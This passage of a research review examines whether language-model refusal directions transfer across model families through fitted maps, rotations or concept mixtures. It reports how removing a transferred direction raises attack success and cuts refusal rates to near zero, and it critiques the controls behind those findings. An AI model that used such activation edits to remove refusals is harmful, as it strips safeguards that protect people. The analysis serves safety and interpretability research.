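The two-dimensional example from earlier shows why this can work. Rotating a model by a quarter turn moved its refusal direction from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine between these is zero, although the rotated network computes exactly the same function. Now suppose that nobody knows about the rotation, but two harmless prompts give the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the original and (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in the copy. These two pairs determine the map, and it carries the original refusal direction to

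0.6 × (0, 1) + 0.8 × (−1, 0) = (−0.8, 0.6)

which is the copy's own. A raw cosine near zero therefore only shows that two models use different coordinates. With real models, researchers run many prompts through both and choose the map that brings the first model's activations as close as possible to the second's. They may allow any linear map or only a rotation.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* did this between transformers and models that replace some or all of the attention steps with other mechanisms. The table shows how often a judge model labelled answers to harmful requests as unsafe after each edit.

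| Source and target | Kind of map | Unedited | Own direction removed | Mapped direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba to Mistral 7B | Any linear map | 26.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba to Llama 3.1 8B | Any linear map | 2.5% | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Falcon3-Mamba | Any linear map | 0.0% | 42.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B to Falcon-Mamba | Rotation only | 10.5% | 41.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
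| Llama 3.1 8B to RWKV-6 | Rotation only | 3.0% | – | 54.7% | 32.3% |

In Mistral, the mapped direction raised attack success from 26.5% to 60.0%, while the random control raised it only to 27.0%. The RWKV-6 result is much less specific to the mapped direction, because a random direction alone produced more than half of the increase.

### What the map can supply by itself

The Mistral result is weaker evidence of a common geometry than it looks, because the researchers fitted the map on harmful and harmless prompts run through both models. A flexible map fitted this way learns how the target separates the two kinds of prompt, so it can turn even an unrelated direction partly toward the target's refusal direction. When the researchers mapped random directions, the results had cosines of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction.

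In the Mistral pair, the effect had looked unspecific when compared with an ordinary mapped random direction. The 27.0% comes from a random direction with the leaked part removed, while the borrowed direction kept whatever had leaked into it. The comparison shows that the refusal part of the mapped direction matters, but not that this part came from Falcon-Mamba.

The researchers saw the problem and repeated the test with rotations, which they argue cannot create a direction. This worked well in Falcon-Mamba. In Mistral, attack success reached 92.5%, but they rightly discount that result because only 3.0% of the replies were coherent.

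Limiting the map to a rotation also restricts it less than it might seem, because any direction can be rotated onto any other. If the fitting prompts differ mainly in whether they are harmful, the best rotation will align that difference in the two models. As a check, the researchers fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, and a harm classifier transferred with it did worse than chance. But the mismatching presumably paired harmful prompts with harmless ones. Mismatching prompts only within each group would be a stricter test of whether the models share more than the distinction between harmful and harmless.

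They also report that the transferred classifier performs poorly on the same categories of harm as the target's own classifier, and argue that this rules out the possibility that the map merely recovered the target's own direction. This seems backwards, because such a map would produce nearly the same classifier, with the same weaknesses.

*Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) transfers refusal through concepts instead of a fitted map. The method describes the source model's refusal direction as a mixture of 20 concept directions, including legal language, mathematics and politeness. It then mixes the target model's directions for these concepts in the same proportions. For example, if the source's refusal direction is 0.7 times its deception direction plus 0.5 times its legal-language direction, the method gives the target's deception and legal-language directions those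 same weights.

Across eight pairs of models, refusal rates fell from 92–99% to 0–14%. In one pair, the transferred mixture lowered the refusal rate by 81.0 percentage points, while a random direction lowered it by 2.1 and a mixture for mathematics raised it by 1.2. This suggests that the effect is specific to the transferred mixture.

Cristofano writes that the method uses no harmful prompts or refusal labels on the target, but an appendix defines one concept by contrasting harmful requests with benign fact-checking, another by contrasting compliant answers with refusals, and a third by contrasting stock refusals with blunt demands. The first contrast is close to the definition of a refusal direction, so the concept directions used for the transfer may well include the target's own refusal direction. Repeating the transfer without these three concepts would show how much the result depends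 on them.

Cristofano uses "universal" only for the models tested and doesn't claim that every future model will have the same structure. One of the tested models is hard to identify because the paper calls it GPT-OSS-20B and cites OpenAI's model card, but also describes it as an anonymised internal research model.

### The case for a common geometry

The best evidence comes from maps fitted only on harmless text. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred refusal directions among 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They fitted one set of maps on 5,400 ordinary questions. Adding the mapped direction made the target models refuse harmless prompts 54% as much as adding their own direction did, and removing it reduced refusals of harmful prompts 71% as much. Random directions, including some mapped the same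 way, had at most 4% of the effect of the models' own directions. The fitting data did not involve refusal and the families were pretrained separately, so neither leakage nor inheritance is a likely explanation.

When the researchers added harmful and harmless prompts to the fitting data, the first figure rose to 102%, and 16 prompts of each kind were enough. This is a better result for anyone who wants the transfer to work, but it is weaker evidence of a shared geometry. If a map A turns the source's activations on such prompts into the target's, then it also does so for their averages:

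A(source harmful average − source harmless average) ≈ target harmful average − target harmless average

The right-hand side is the target's own refusal direction before scaling. A source model that separates the two kinds of prompt in almost any way could therefore pass the test. The mapped random control doesn't rule this out, because it used only the map for ordinary questions. A direction computed in the target from the same 32 prompts did nearly as well, at 97%. Armstrong and colleagues accept that the transfer saves no work here, but still take it as evidence that the mechanisms correspond.

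They also explain why the harmless maps fall short. Let c be the share of the source's direction that the fitting data cover, from 0 to 1. If the two models correspond linearly, the angle θ between the carried direction and the target's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair. Ordinary questions gave an average c of 0.88, which allows an angle of up to 28 degrees even if κ is 1. The extra prompts raised c to 0.995 and lowered this limit to 6 degrees. Maps fitted only on school mathematics recovered 2% of the effect, as one would expect if the questions hardly vary along the refusal direction.

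The formula assumes that the models correspond, so it can't prove that they do. The missing 46% could come from poor coverage or from real differences between the models. Fitting the map on harmless text about dangerous subjects, such as crime reports and safety manuals, might help distinguish these two causes.

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, reach a similar result without fitting a map. They describe every direction by its cosines with a model's activations on 300 reference prompts, so a vector from any model becomes a list of 300 numbers. For ten kinds of behaviour, directions from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi had an average cosine of 0.79 in these coordinates. They steered Mistral with a refusal direction averaged from the other families. The refusal rate on one test set was 46 points higher with the strongest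 push toward refusal than with the strongest push away from it, while a random vector had little effect.

The 0.79 is probably somewhat high because it comes from the layer in each model that gave the best agreement. Still, two quite different methods both find a common structure that affects behaviour. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) uses the same kind of design for image generators, with a map fitted only on benign prompts.

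### The case against a common geometry

Gemma is an exception to this agreement. In Kim and Han's coordinates, its directions had an average cosine of only 0.19 with those of the other four families. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) also found that maps to and from Gemma were consistently worse. Gemma may represent these behaviours differently, or the methods may work poorly on its activations. Armstrong and colleagues' results give some support to the second explanation. When they included harmful prompts in fitting their maps, they recovered at least 97% of the refusal effect in every target, including three Gemma models. But those maps could also most easily have learned the target's refusal direction from the prompts themselves.

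The correspondence between families also can't be fully described by a single rotation. Sudakov and colleagues learned maps for 42 ordered pairs of chat models and let each layer of one model draw on all the layers of the other. The best maps used a band of neighbouring layers. Restricting each layer to one counterpart made the maps clearly worse, and so did using the same correspondence for every prompt. Refusal-suppressing vectors worked better when transferred with the flexible maps than with simpler ones. Copying a direction from one layer of an instruct model to the same layer of a fine-tune relies on a much closer match, which exists because the fine-tune inherited its layers.

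Separate pretraining doesn't make two chat models fully independent either. Their developers may have trained them on similar public examples of refusals, or on text written by the same earlier chatbots. A shared way of refusing could then come from this overlap in training data, so it wouldn't show that safety training naturally produces it.

Finally, most of these results would look the same if the families shared only a representation of harm. Kim and Han call their direction "refusal" but define it by harmful and benign prompts, as nearly everyone does. Even when a borrowed direction makes a model refuse a harmless request, it may do so by making the model represent the request as harmful, which would trigger the refusal behavior the model learned in its own safety training. One could test this by taking the harm direction from a base model, which has had no refusal training, and carrying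 it into another family's chat model through a map fitted on harmless text. If it controlled refusal as well as a chat model's direction does, a shared representation of harm would be enough to explain the transfer. Armstrong and colleagues included four base models, but only in tests of correctness and sentiment.
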